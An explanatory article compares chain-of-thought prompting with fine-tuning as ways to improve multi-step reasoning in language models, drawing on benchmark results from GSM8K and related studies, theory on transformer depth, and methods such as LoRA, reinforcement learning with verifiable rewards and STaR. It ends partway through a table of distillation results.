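# Chain-of-Thought Prompting and Fine-Tuning as Separate Ways to Change Language Model Reasoning

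## What is the difference between changing a model's input and changing its weights?

Chain-of-thought prompting and fine-tuning both change how a large language model works through a problem. A large language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Chain-of-thought prompting changes the model's input, usually by putting a few problems with worked solutions before the question. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights. Researchers have used both to get better answers to problems that take several steps, such as school arithmetic, and the two often operate together. For example, anyone who types a question into a current reasoning model is prompting a network that its developer has already fine-tuned.

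A little notation makes the difference exact. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let x stand for the prompt, meaning all the text the model has before it answers, and y for the output. Let θ (theta) stand for the weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers. The model is then a conditional probability distribution, p_θ(y | x): the probability of output y given prompt x, for a network with weights θ. It produces the output one token at a time, so the probability of the whole is a product:

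p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) × p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token the model writes is added to the text from which it computes the next one. Written reasoning can therefore affect the answer. For example, a subtotal the model writes becomes input to the steps after it. Prompting replaces the input x with different text x′ and leaves the weights θ unchanged. Fine-tuning replaces θ with new weights θ′, which then apply to every prompt.

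### Changing the input

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, sorts prompts by the number of demonstrations they contain. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, called an exemplar, and a few-shot prompt adds several. The paper's few-shot experiments typically used 10 to 100 exemplars, because that was how many fit into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once. *The Prompt Report* (2024) reprints the paper's illustration, which gives an instruction to translate English to French, the pair "sea otter" and "loutre de mer", and then the word "cheese" for the model to translate.

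Brown and colleagues called the resulting change in behaviour in-context learning, although the model's weights stay the same. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples in the prompt or recognises one from its training. The same question applies to any claim that a prompt has elicited reasoning.

An exemplar can give only the answer or also show the working. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. Chain-of-thought prompting elicits these steps through the prompt and leaves θ unchanged. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used exemplars made of a question, a chain of thought and an answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also describes a zero-shot version, which has no exemplars and puts "Let's think step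 by step" before the answer.

### Changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a trained model and a set of pairs (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is the text that should follow it. Training adjusts the weights θ in small steps to raise the sum of log p_θ(y | x) over all the pairs, which makes the target texts more probable. If the targets are worked solutions, the model becomes more likely to write solutions of that kind.

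Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no target text. The model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the accepted ones more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, for a method in which a checking function takes the place of the learned model that earlier systems used to score answers. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average, over the model's own outputs, of

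r(x, y) − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

Here r is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails. For mathematics, the check compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs a set of tests. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. In this basic form, the reward does not depend on the intermediate steps, so nobody has to write them out in advance.

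Either kind of training can change every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A. Their product is added to the original, so the model computes with W₀ + BA. A square matrix 12,288 entries wide, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 4, B is 12,288 by 4 and A is 4 by 12,288, so there are only 98,304 numbers to train.

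Researchers still disagree somewhat about how closely LoRA imitates full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines, which sells fine-tuning as a service, reports in its documentation, *LoRA Primer*, that the two perform equally well in reinforcement learning, even when LoRA uses small ranks. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so equal scores need not mean the same change inside the network. Both methods change the weights from θ to θ′, so the disagreement doesn't affect the comparison with prompting.

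### One problem under four conditions

Wei and colleagues open with a problem about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The question is how many apples it has now. They put this question in two prompts, each of which first shows one solved problem, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The plain prompt gives only the answer to Roger's problem, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt differs only in that it also shows the working, which is that two cans of three make 6 and 5 + 6 = 11.

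Now suppose someone fine-tunes the same model on several thousand worked solutions to other word problems. Wei and colleagues did not test this on the apple problem, so the right-hand column below is hypothetical.

| Prompt | Original weights θ | Fine-tuned weights θ′ (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: exemplar with answer only | 27, without steps (wrong) | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 (correct) |
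| Chain of thought: exemplar with working | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 (correct) | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 (correct) |

Moving down the left column changes only the input x, and moving along the top row changes only the weights θ. Both changes can produce the same text, so the output alone does not show which one was made. The top right cell is the least certain of the four because the exemplar shows a bare answer while the training favours written steps, and a real model might produce either. Testing whether the two interventions together help more than either alone requires measuring accuracy over many problems, since an answer to a single problem cannot improve if it is already correct.

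Most of the studies take their problems from GSM8K, a dataset that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues assembled at OpenAI and described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains about 8,500 school mathematics problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She has 4 × 24 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 / 16 = 6. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2 per cent of the problems contain a serious error.

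The dataset suits a comparison of prompting with fine-tuning because every problem comes with a solution in ordinary language, which can be used as a training target or as an exemplar in a prompt. Wei and colleagues took some of their exemplars from the training portion. The problems were hard for language models in 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the largest GPT-3, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, would need at least a hundred times more training data to solve 80 per cent of them.

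### Costs, side effects and access

Fine-tuning usually needs far more data than prompting. Brown and colleagues wrote that it typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and used the same eight for four of their five mathematics benchmarks. They stressed that good worked solutions take much more work to collect than bare answers, which was a large part of their case for prompting. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has since weakened that argument because it needs only problems and checkable answers.

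Prompting and fine-tuning incur their computing costs at different times. Fine-tuning is mostly a one-off expense, and adapters have greatly reduced it. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) gives a price, from July 2026, of $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. If a GSM8K problem and its solution run to 200 tokens, which is a rough guess, one pass through the training problems uses 1.5 million tokens and costs about 66 cents. Obtaining the solutions therefore costs more than training on them.

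A prompt takes very little effort to write, but the model has to process it with every question. Eight worked exemplars of 100 tokens each add 800 tokens per question, or 800 million over a million questions, before any discount for repeated text. Fine-tuning therefore becomes more worthwhile as the number of questions grows. The chain of thought itself takes extra output tokens with either method.

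A prompt is also easy to undo. Exemplars affect only the conversations that include them, and they leave the weights θ unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects carry over to every conversation. Reversing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights, whereas with LoRA one can subtract BA to recover W₀.

However, a fine-tuned model on a hosted service may not remain available indefinitely. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, a fine-tuned model runs only until the company retires its base model, and the page listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A user can reuse a prompt with the successor model, though it may not work as well.

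The most serious technical difference is that changing a model's weights can affect its performance on other tasks. Exemplars about apples in one prompt don't affect a separate conversation about French grammar, but a change to the weights can affect both conversations because they use the same weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then retested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but substantially weakened the model's old abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. Reinforcement learning reached similar scores on the new task and left the old abilities nearly unchanged.

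They argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it works on answers the model already gives with some probability, and so tends to settle on a solution close to the original model. In a small image-classification experiment, they built supervised targets that stayed as close as possible to the original outputs, and training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The amount of forgetting therefore seems to depend on how far training shifts the outputs, not just on whether the weights change.

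Anyone who can send text to a model can change x, but changing θ requires access to the weights or to a service run by someone who has them. This is getting easier for open-weight models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines published the full weights of its model Inkling and also offered it for fine-tuning on its own service, Tinker. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* explains that Tinker uses LoRA, which lets several training runs share the same hardware.

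OpenAI, by contrast, closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and its remaining fine-tuning customers will be unable to start new jobs after 6 January 2027. The software company Tessl noted at the time that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude could still be fine-tuned through managed services on cloud platforms. But a growing share of OpenAI's customers can change only the prompt, not the weights.

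### From trained steps to prompted steps and back

Training produced written reasoning before prompting did. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written rationales. They trained a small recurrent network from scratch to write a rationale and then choose an option. It got 36.4 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five options. Standard networks trained on the same rationales stayed at about 20 per cent. The successful network also had built-in arithmetic operations, so the rationales alone were not enough for networks of that size.

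The steps made a clearer difference with large pretrained models. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 on GSM8K to write out the steps, and it solved 20.6 per cent of the test problems. When they fine-tuned it to give the answer directly, it solved 5.2 per cent.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) used both fine-tuning and prompting to get models to write intermediate results, such as the carried digits in a long addition, into a "scratchpad". On evaluating polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 8.8 to 20.1 per cent with four exemplars and no training, and from 31.8 to 50.7 per cent with fine-tuning. These figures are not a fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, because the prompted model had 137 billion parameters and the fine-tuned one had 8 billion. They do show that writing out intermediate steps helped with both methods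 before chain-of-thought prompting had its name.

Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt. They wrote the reasoning steps in everyday language and applied the method well beyond arithmetic. With eight exemplars in the prompt, a large enough model overtook the best fine-tuned system on GSM8K.

Since then, developers have returned to training step-by-step reasoning into the weights. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without any worked solutions. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and how the response was laid out. During training, the chains of thought grew longer and began to include checking and backtracking, and accuracy on the AIME 2024, a competition far harder than GSM8K,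 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

Even there the input mattered, because a fixed template with an instruction to reason before answering was used throughout training. Users of a reasoning model no longer have to ask for reasoning, so the "original weights" in a recent prompting experiment are often already fine-tuned to write a chain of thought.

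## How does a chain-of-thought prompt change the output of a fixed model?

A chain-of-thought prompt changes which steps a model is likely to write, and those steps change which answer is likely to follow. Suppose a model reads a prompt x, writes a chain of thought c and ends with an answer a. The probability of that answer is a sum over every chain that could come before it:

p_θ(a | x) = Σ_c p_θ(c | x) × p_θ(a | x, c)

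Here p_θ(c | x) is the probability that the model writes the chain c, and p_θ(a | x, c) is the probability that it then gives the answer a. The sum includes an empty chain for the case where the model answers immediately. Replacing the prompt x with another prompt x′ can change both probabilities, even though θ stays the same.

The cafeteria problem, whose answer is 9, shows how large the effect can be. All the numbers in this table are invented.

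| What the model writes before its answer | Probability with the plain prompt | Probability with the chain-of-thought prompt | Chance that the answer is then 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Sound steps | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Faulty steps | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

With the plain prompt, the probability of answering 9 is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05, or about 0.15. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.05, or about 0.68. For simplicity, the last column is the same for both prompts, so the whole gain comes from making sound steps more probable. The model could already write sound steps with the plain prompt, but the probability was only 0.06, compared with 0.70 with the chain-of-thought prompt.

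A chain of thought in the output does not guarantee that the answer came from it. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) points out that the probability of the answer depends on the question as well as the chain, so a model can answer from the question alone. Earlier researchers had found models making an error in the chain and still giving the right answer.

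### Why written steps add computing power

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent operations the model can do in one pass. Writing tokens gets around this limit because the model feeds each one back into the bottom layer and can build on it in the next pass. A 50-layer model that writes 100 tokens can run a calculation up to about 5,000 layers deep.

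Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime to keep the numbers small. They proved that a transformer of any fixed depth that has to answer at once will get some long inputs wrong, even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the input. They also proved that, with a chain of thought, five layers and a constant width are enough to write out a correct solution to an arithmetic expression of any given length, one operation at a time, and that four layers are enough for the equations.

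The negative half of this result depends on the conjecture, which most complexity theorists believe, that the classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that take majority votes. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits with simpler gates can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. A transformer that answers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰, and both tasks are at least as hard as any problem in NC¹.

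How much power a chain adds depends on its length, which Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured against the length n of the input:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| About log n | Little more than with no steps. It still cannot decide whether a path connects two points in a directed graph, under standard conjectures. |
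| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, meaning a process that reads one symbol at a time and keeps track of a fixed number of states. |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. |

A finite-state machine can follow a shuffle of five cups. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each move has to work out only one move at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without such notes, a transformer of fixed depth cannot follow arbitrarily long shuffles, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, while an unlimited chain lets them simulate any Turing machine.

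The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Feng and colleagues also list as an open question how a particular prompt triggers a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, and a slightly modified normalisation step. Feng and colleagues did find some evidence that training can produce suitable weights. They trained small transformers from scratch on a million examples per dataset, and three-layer models reached near-perfect accuracy when the examples included the steps. Models trained on answers alone mostly stayed below 60 per cent.

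The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit, while a typical school problem has only a few steps. A network with dozens of layers might be deep enough to solve the apple problem in one pass, so depth alone probably doesn't explain why written steps help there. Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, offer an explanation that fits short problems better. They found that GSM8K problems involve 3.93 variables on average, but each solution step involves only 2.19. If every variable could take 100 values, a lookup table for a four-variable problem would need 100 million entries, and one for a two-variable step would need 10,000. A model isn't a lookup table, but by the same logic it needs far less training data to learn the individual steps than to learn to answer the question directly.

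### What Wei and colleagues measured

In the original experiments on chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues tested whether real models benefit in this way. They gave the plain and chain-of-thought prompts, each with the same eight questions, to five families of models: Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2, and OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex. They used a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so its weights, though fixed during the experiment, were not those of the original model.

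These are their GSM8K scores from 2022, in per cent. These and the other pre-2025 scores below are historical and show how prompts affected the models of the time.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Answers only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| UL2 | 20 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
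| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The gains were largest on problems with several steps. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that need more than one operation, chain-of-thought prompting raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 42.2 to 94.7 per cent. On problems that need a single operation, its accuracy was 94.1 per cent with both standard and chain-of-thought prompts.

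The best earlier result on GSM8K, 55 per cent, came from a 175-billion-weight GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on worked solutions and paired with a verifier, a second trained model that picks the best of many candidate answers. PaLM's 56.9 per cent was only 1.9 points higher, and PaLM was three times the size. A fairer comparison is between the two versions of GPT-3, where prompting reached 46.9 per cent and fine-tuning without the verifier reached 33. However, the prompted version had also had OpenAI's instruction training, so the difference may not be due to prompting alone.

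Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models with about 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains, and often did worse than when they answered directly. In terms of the sum, the prompt moved probability from direct answers to faulty steps. But the table doesn't support a sharp threshold, since the PaLM model with 62 billion weights tripled its score. The threshold also isn't fixed across language models. By 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind had found that asking Mistral-7B, which has only 7 billion weights, to think step by step raised its GSM8K score from 9.9 to 17.5 per cent.

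To find out what larger models do better, Wei and colleagues sorted 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM by type of error. In 20 of them the model misunderstood the question, and in 18 it left out a step. The 540-billion-parameter version corrected many errors of both kinds. For example, one problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces Tracy could cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6, while the larger one converted the length to 48 inches and divided by 6.

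### What in the chain makes the difference?

Unlike a bare answer, a worked exemplar contains an equation, leads to a longer output, and may help the model access relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested each of these possible explanations with a separate prompt. The scores are for the largest LaMDA model on GSM8K.

| What the exemplars led the model to write | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 6.5 |
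| An equation, then the answer | 5.4 |
| A row of dots as long as the equation, then the answer | 6.4 |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1 |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3 |

Prompting for only an equation failed because the model often could not turn the story into the right formula in one step. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong session and 25 per cent more in the second. Asked for only an equation, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. With a full chain of thought, it first worked out the 5 points for the second half, then added them to the 4 to get 9. Writing only the equation helped on easier problem sets, where the equation follows almost directly from the wording.

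The dots gave the model more tokens to process but no intermediate results. This fits the argument about depth, because a dot is the same whatever the network has just computed, so it carries no result back to the bottom layer for the next pass.

When the worked examples in the prompt gave the reasoning after the answer, LaMDA could still draw on any knowledge they brought up, but the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting disappeared. The steps therefore have to come before the answer to affect it, which is evidence that the model was using its chains of thought, at least on average.

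These results come from a weak model, LaMDA, whose best score among them was 14.3 per cent, although Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GSM8K with PaLM. The wording of the exemplars mattered less than whether the steps came before or after the answer. When two other people wrote reasoning for the same eight questions, LaMDA scored 15.5 and 17.6 per cent with their versions. It scored 11.1 per cent with a deliberately terse version. Some tasks were more sensitive to how the exemplars were written. When the model had to keep track of coin flips, accuracy ranged from 71.4 to 99.6 per cent depending on who had written them.

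### Chains without exemplars

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which replaces the exemplars with "Let's think step by step". After the model wrote its reasoning, they gave it the question and that reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The two stages match the two factors in the sum, since the model first produces the reasoning c from the prompt and then the answer a from the prompt and c.

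The instruction raised the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K, and from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith. In the same tests, the model scored 15.6 per cent on GSM8K when given eight exemplars with only answers, and 48.7 per cent when the eight exemplars included full reasoning. The short instruction, which contains no mathematics, therefore provided most of the benefit of worked exemplars on GSM8K.

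However, the phrase had to ask for reasoning. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith. The model scored 74.5 per cent with "Let's think about this logically", but 18.8 per cent with "Don't think. Just feel" and 15.5 per cent with "Abrakadabra!", both close to the 17.7 per cent it scored with no phrase.

Most of these experiments used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This produces a single chain, and one bad step can make the final answer wrong. Self-consistency instead samples many chains and takes the most common final answer, which comes closer to choosing the answer with the highest total probability across all chains. With the same weights and the same step-by-step instruction, self-consistency raised the largest PaLM's score on GSM8K from 43.0 to 70.1 per cent.

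Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, removed the instruction too. They gave PaLM-2 Large, a model without instruction training, only the question and a marker for the answer. They then made it start with each of the ten most probable first tokens in turn and continue greedily from there. One question was about 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60 per cent of that price. The usual greedy output was $60, which is wrong. A less probable opening, "We can calculate", led to a full chain of reasoning and the correct answer, $64.

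Wang and Zhou chose among the ten outputs by measuring the gap in probability between the most likely token and the runner-up, averaged over the tokens of the answer. This gap tended to be much wider when the answer followed a chain of thought. When they picked the output with the widest gap for each of 100 GSM8K questions, 88 per cent of the picks contained a chain of thought. On the full test set, the method raised accuracy from 34.8 to 63.2 per cent. Ordinary sampling with a majority vote reached only 40.6 per cent, because nearly all the samples began with a direct answer.

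Wang and Zhou's decoding results are the best direct evidence that a model already gives some probability to sound chains of thought when asked a plain question. The prompt is still useful, however. PaLM-2 Large scored 75.1 per cent with the step-by-step instruction and a single greedy output, and 87.0 per cent when Wang and Zhou combined the instruction with their decoding method. Sound chains were also harder to find on artificial puzzles, where the model usually succeeded if the solution took one or two steps but began to fail at three or more.

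### Do exemplars locate a skill or teach one?

There are two main accounts of what the examples in a prompt do. On the locating account, the model learned the task during training, and the examples only indicate which task to perform. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) proposed this in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* after finding that GPT-3 sometimes did better with a well-written instruction than with examples. On the teaching account, the examples give the model a procedure it would not otherwise have used, and the model applies it to the new question.

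*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) put the locating account into mathematics. It treats training text as a mixture of documents generated by different hidden concepts, such as a topic, a format or a task. A model trained on the mixture has to work out which concept lies behind the text so far. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes the resulting prediction as another sum, here with τ for the concept and y for the next piece of text:

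p(y | x) = Σ_τ p(y | x, τ) × p(τ | x)

The exemplars change the output by changing p(τ | x), the probability of each concept τ given the prompt x. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 1 in 100 question-and-answer documents show their working, and that a worked exemplar is ten times as likely to appear in one of those as in a document that gives only answers. The odds that the prompt comes from a document with working start at 1 to 99. Each worked exemplar multiplies those odds by 10, so two make them about even and four make them about 100 to 1. This change occurs in the network's temporary activity as it reads the prompt.

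If exemplars help the model find a skill it already has, a short instruction should work nearly as well, the first few exemplars should bring most of the benefit, and no prompt should get the model to follow a procedure it never learned in training. If the model instead learns the procedure from the exemplars, the details of the procedure should matter, and a clear enough demonstration should work even for an unfamiliar method.

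Results on school arithmetic fit the locating account fairly well. In tests by Kojima and colleagues, GPT-3 scored 78.7 per cent on MultiArith with the instruction alone, 84.8 with two worked exemplars and 93.0 with eight. They also tested it on multiple-choice algebra, using multiple-choice questions about everyday life as exemplars. These contained no algebra, but accuracy still rose from 22.4 to 31.9 per cent, close to the 33.5 reached with the instruction. The same exemplars raised accuracy on MultiArith, where the answer is a number, only to 27.0 per cent, so exemplars seem to work partly by locating the answer format.

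The evidence that exemplars can teach a model comes mostly from artificial tasks. Kang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose numbers from a list with the largest possible sum, without choosing two adjacent numbers. They wrote two sets of exemplars for the same algorithm, one that compared quantities without first writing out their values and one that stated every value before comparing them. Stating the values first improved accuracy by more than 20 per cent in many cases. Wang and Zhou likewise concluded that exemplars mostly bring out reasoning chains the model already has for ordinary mathematics, but play a "teaching" role in puzzles such as working out who is lying from a series of statements.

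Neither result settles whether exemplars teach the model a procedure or locate one it had already learned. A fuller demonstration might only locate a more careful style of working that the model already had. Which tasks need teaching also depends on the model. Wang and Zhou's decoding method brought PaLM-2 Large to only 55 per cent on puzzles with four coin flips, which might suggest that the model needed teaching. But Kojima and colleagues' GPT-3, which did have instruction training, reached 91.4 per cent on four flips with no exemplars. Locating better explains the GSM8K results, and teaching remains plausible where a procedure is rare in training text. More decisive tests use exemplars with wrong reasoning, or problems longer than those in the exemplars.

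### Which tasks benefit?

How much a chain-of-thought prompt improves accuracy depends on the task. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched 4,642 conference papers from 2024 and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers. On average, the prompts raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as tracking or sorting items, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8 per cent with the prompts and 56.1 per cent without them.

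Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, also from 2024, showed the same pattern. Chain-of-thought prompts raised scores on GSM8K by as much as 66.9 points, but made little or no difference on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95 per cent of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Prompts with and without exemplars led to similar conclusions about which tasks benefit, which is again easier to explain if exemplars mainly locate a skill the model already has.

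Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, which for GSM8K was a short Python program, and compared three ways of reaching the answer: the model gave it at once, worked through the plan in writing, or passed the plan to a program that executed it. On many of the datasets, having a plan did not account for most of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Working through the plan in writing helped much more, especially in mathematics, and the external program usually did better still. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, which is consistent with the theory of transformer depth. Commonsense questions rarely require a long calculation, so the extra steps add little.

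## What does fine-tuning on worked reasoning change?

Fine-tuning on worked solutions makes a model more likely to write the steps even when the prompt contains only a question. Like a chain-of-thought prompt, it changes both the probability of each chain and the probability of the answer after that chain.

### One supervised update

The training data are triples (x, c, a), each with a question, a chain and an answer. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the loss

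L(θ) = − Σ [log p_θ(c | x) + log p_θ(a | x, c)]

where the sum runs over all the triples. Both terms split further into one term per token. A chain is usually much longer than its answer, so most of the training signal concerns the chain.

The cafeteria problem shows what an update does, starting from the invented probabilities for the plain prompt. Suppose the model simply chooses between no steps, sound steps and faulty steps, and that each option has a score whose exponential is proportional to its probability. An update towards sound steps raises their score in proportion to 1 minus their probability, and lowers each other score in proportion to that option's own probability. With an unrealistically large step size of 1, the figures change like this:

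| | Before | After one update | After three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Sound steps | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Faulty steps | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Chance of answering 9 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

Fine-tuning on worked reasoning makes faulty steps slightly more likely at first. The update mainly lowers the probability of the direct answer, which was the most probable option, and the other two options, including faulty steps, share the probability it loses.

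A real network has no separate score for each chain. It computes all its probabilities from the same weights, so training on one question affects others. For a small step of size η towards output y on prompt x, the log-probability of another output y′ on prompt x′ changes by about

η × ∇log p_θ(y′ | x′) · ∇log p_θ(y | x)

The gradient for an answer is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more probable. Training on one question helps with another if the gradients for their answers point in similar directions, and hurts if they point in opposing directions. This is why fine-tuning on a few thousand word problems can improve performance on new ones but can also damage unrelated abilities, as Shenfeld and colleagues found.

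### Training on the model's own correct chains

Worked solutions are expensive to collect, but a model can write its own. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and a prompt containing a few worked exemplars. They then ran a loop:

1. The model writes a chain and an answer for each training question.
2. A program discards every chain that ends in a wrong answer.
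3. Training starts from the original GPT-J weights and makes the remaining chains more probable.
4. The newly trained model writes the next set of chains.

The loop stalls when the model stops solving new questions, because a question without a correct chain never enters the training set. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked the model for a chain that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the chain as if it had been produced without help.

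On GSM8K, GPT-J scored 3.1 per cent with worked exemplars in the prompt, 5.8 per cent after fine-tuning on answers alone and 10.7 per cent after STaR. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 36.6, 60.0 and 72.5 per cent, in the same order. A GPT-3 model 30 times larger than GPT-J scored 73.0 per cent on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone.

The filter checks only the answer, so it also lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. This is especially a problem on five-option questions, where a guess is right one time in five. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, the extra chains contained more bad reasoning and the trained model got worse. The method also needs a model with some initial ability, and it did not work with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic.

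STaR is close to reinforcement learning. If the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gradient of the average reward is the average of r × ∇log p_θ(c, a | x) over the model's own outputs. The zero reward removes chains with wrong answers from this average, just as STaR's filter removes them from the training data.

### Moving chains from large models into small ones

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompts did little for small models. Several groups therefore prompted a large model, the teacher, to write chains and fine-tuned a small model, the student, on them. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, called their version Fine-tune-CoT. Their main teacher was a 175-billion-weight GPT-3 with instruction training, which they prompted with "Let's think step by step". They kept the chains that reached the right answer and trained smaller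 GPT-3 models on them, one task at a time. These are scores in per cent for a student with 6.7 billion weights:

| Method | MultiArith | GSM8K | Working out dates | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instruction | 5.0 | 2.4 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Worked exemplars in the prompt | 10.0 | 2.5 | 12.8 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 15.0 | 6.1 | 14.4 | 76.2 |
| Fine-tuning on one chain per question | 33.3 | 6.8 | 60.4 | 56.8 |
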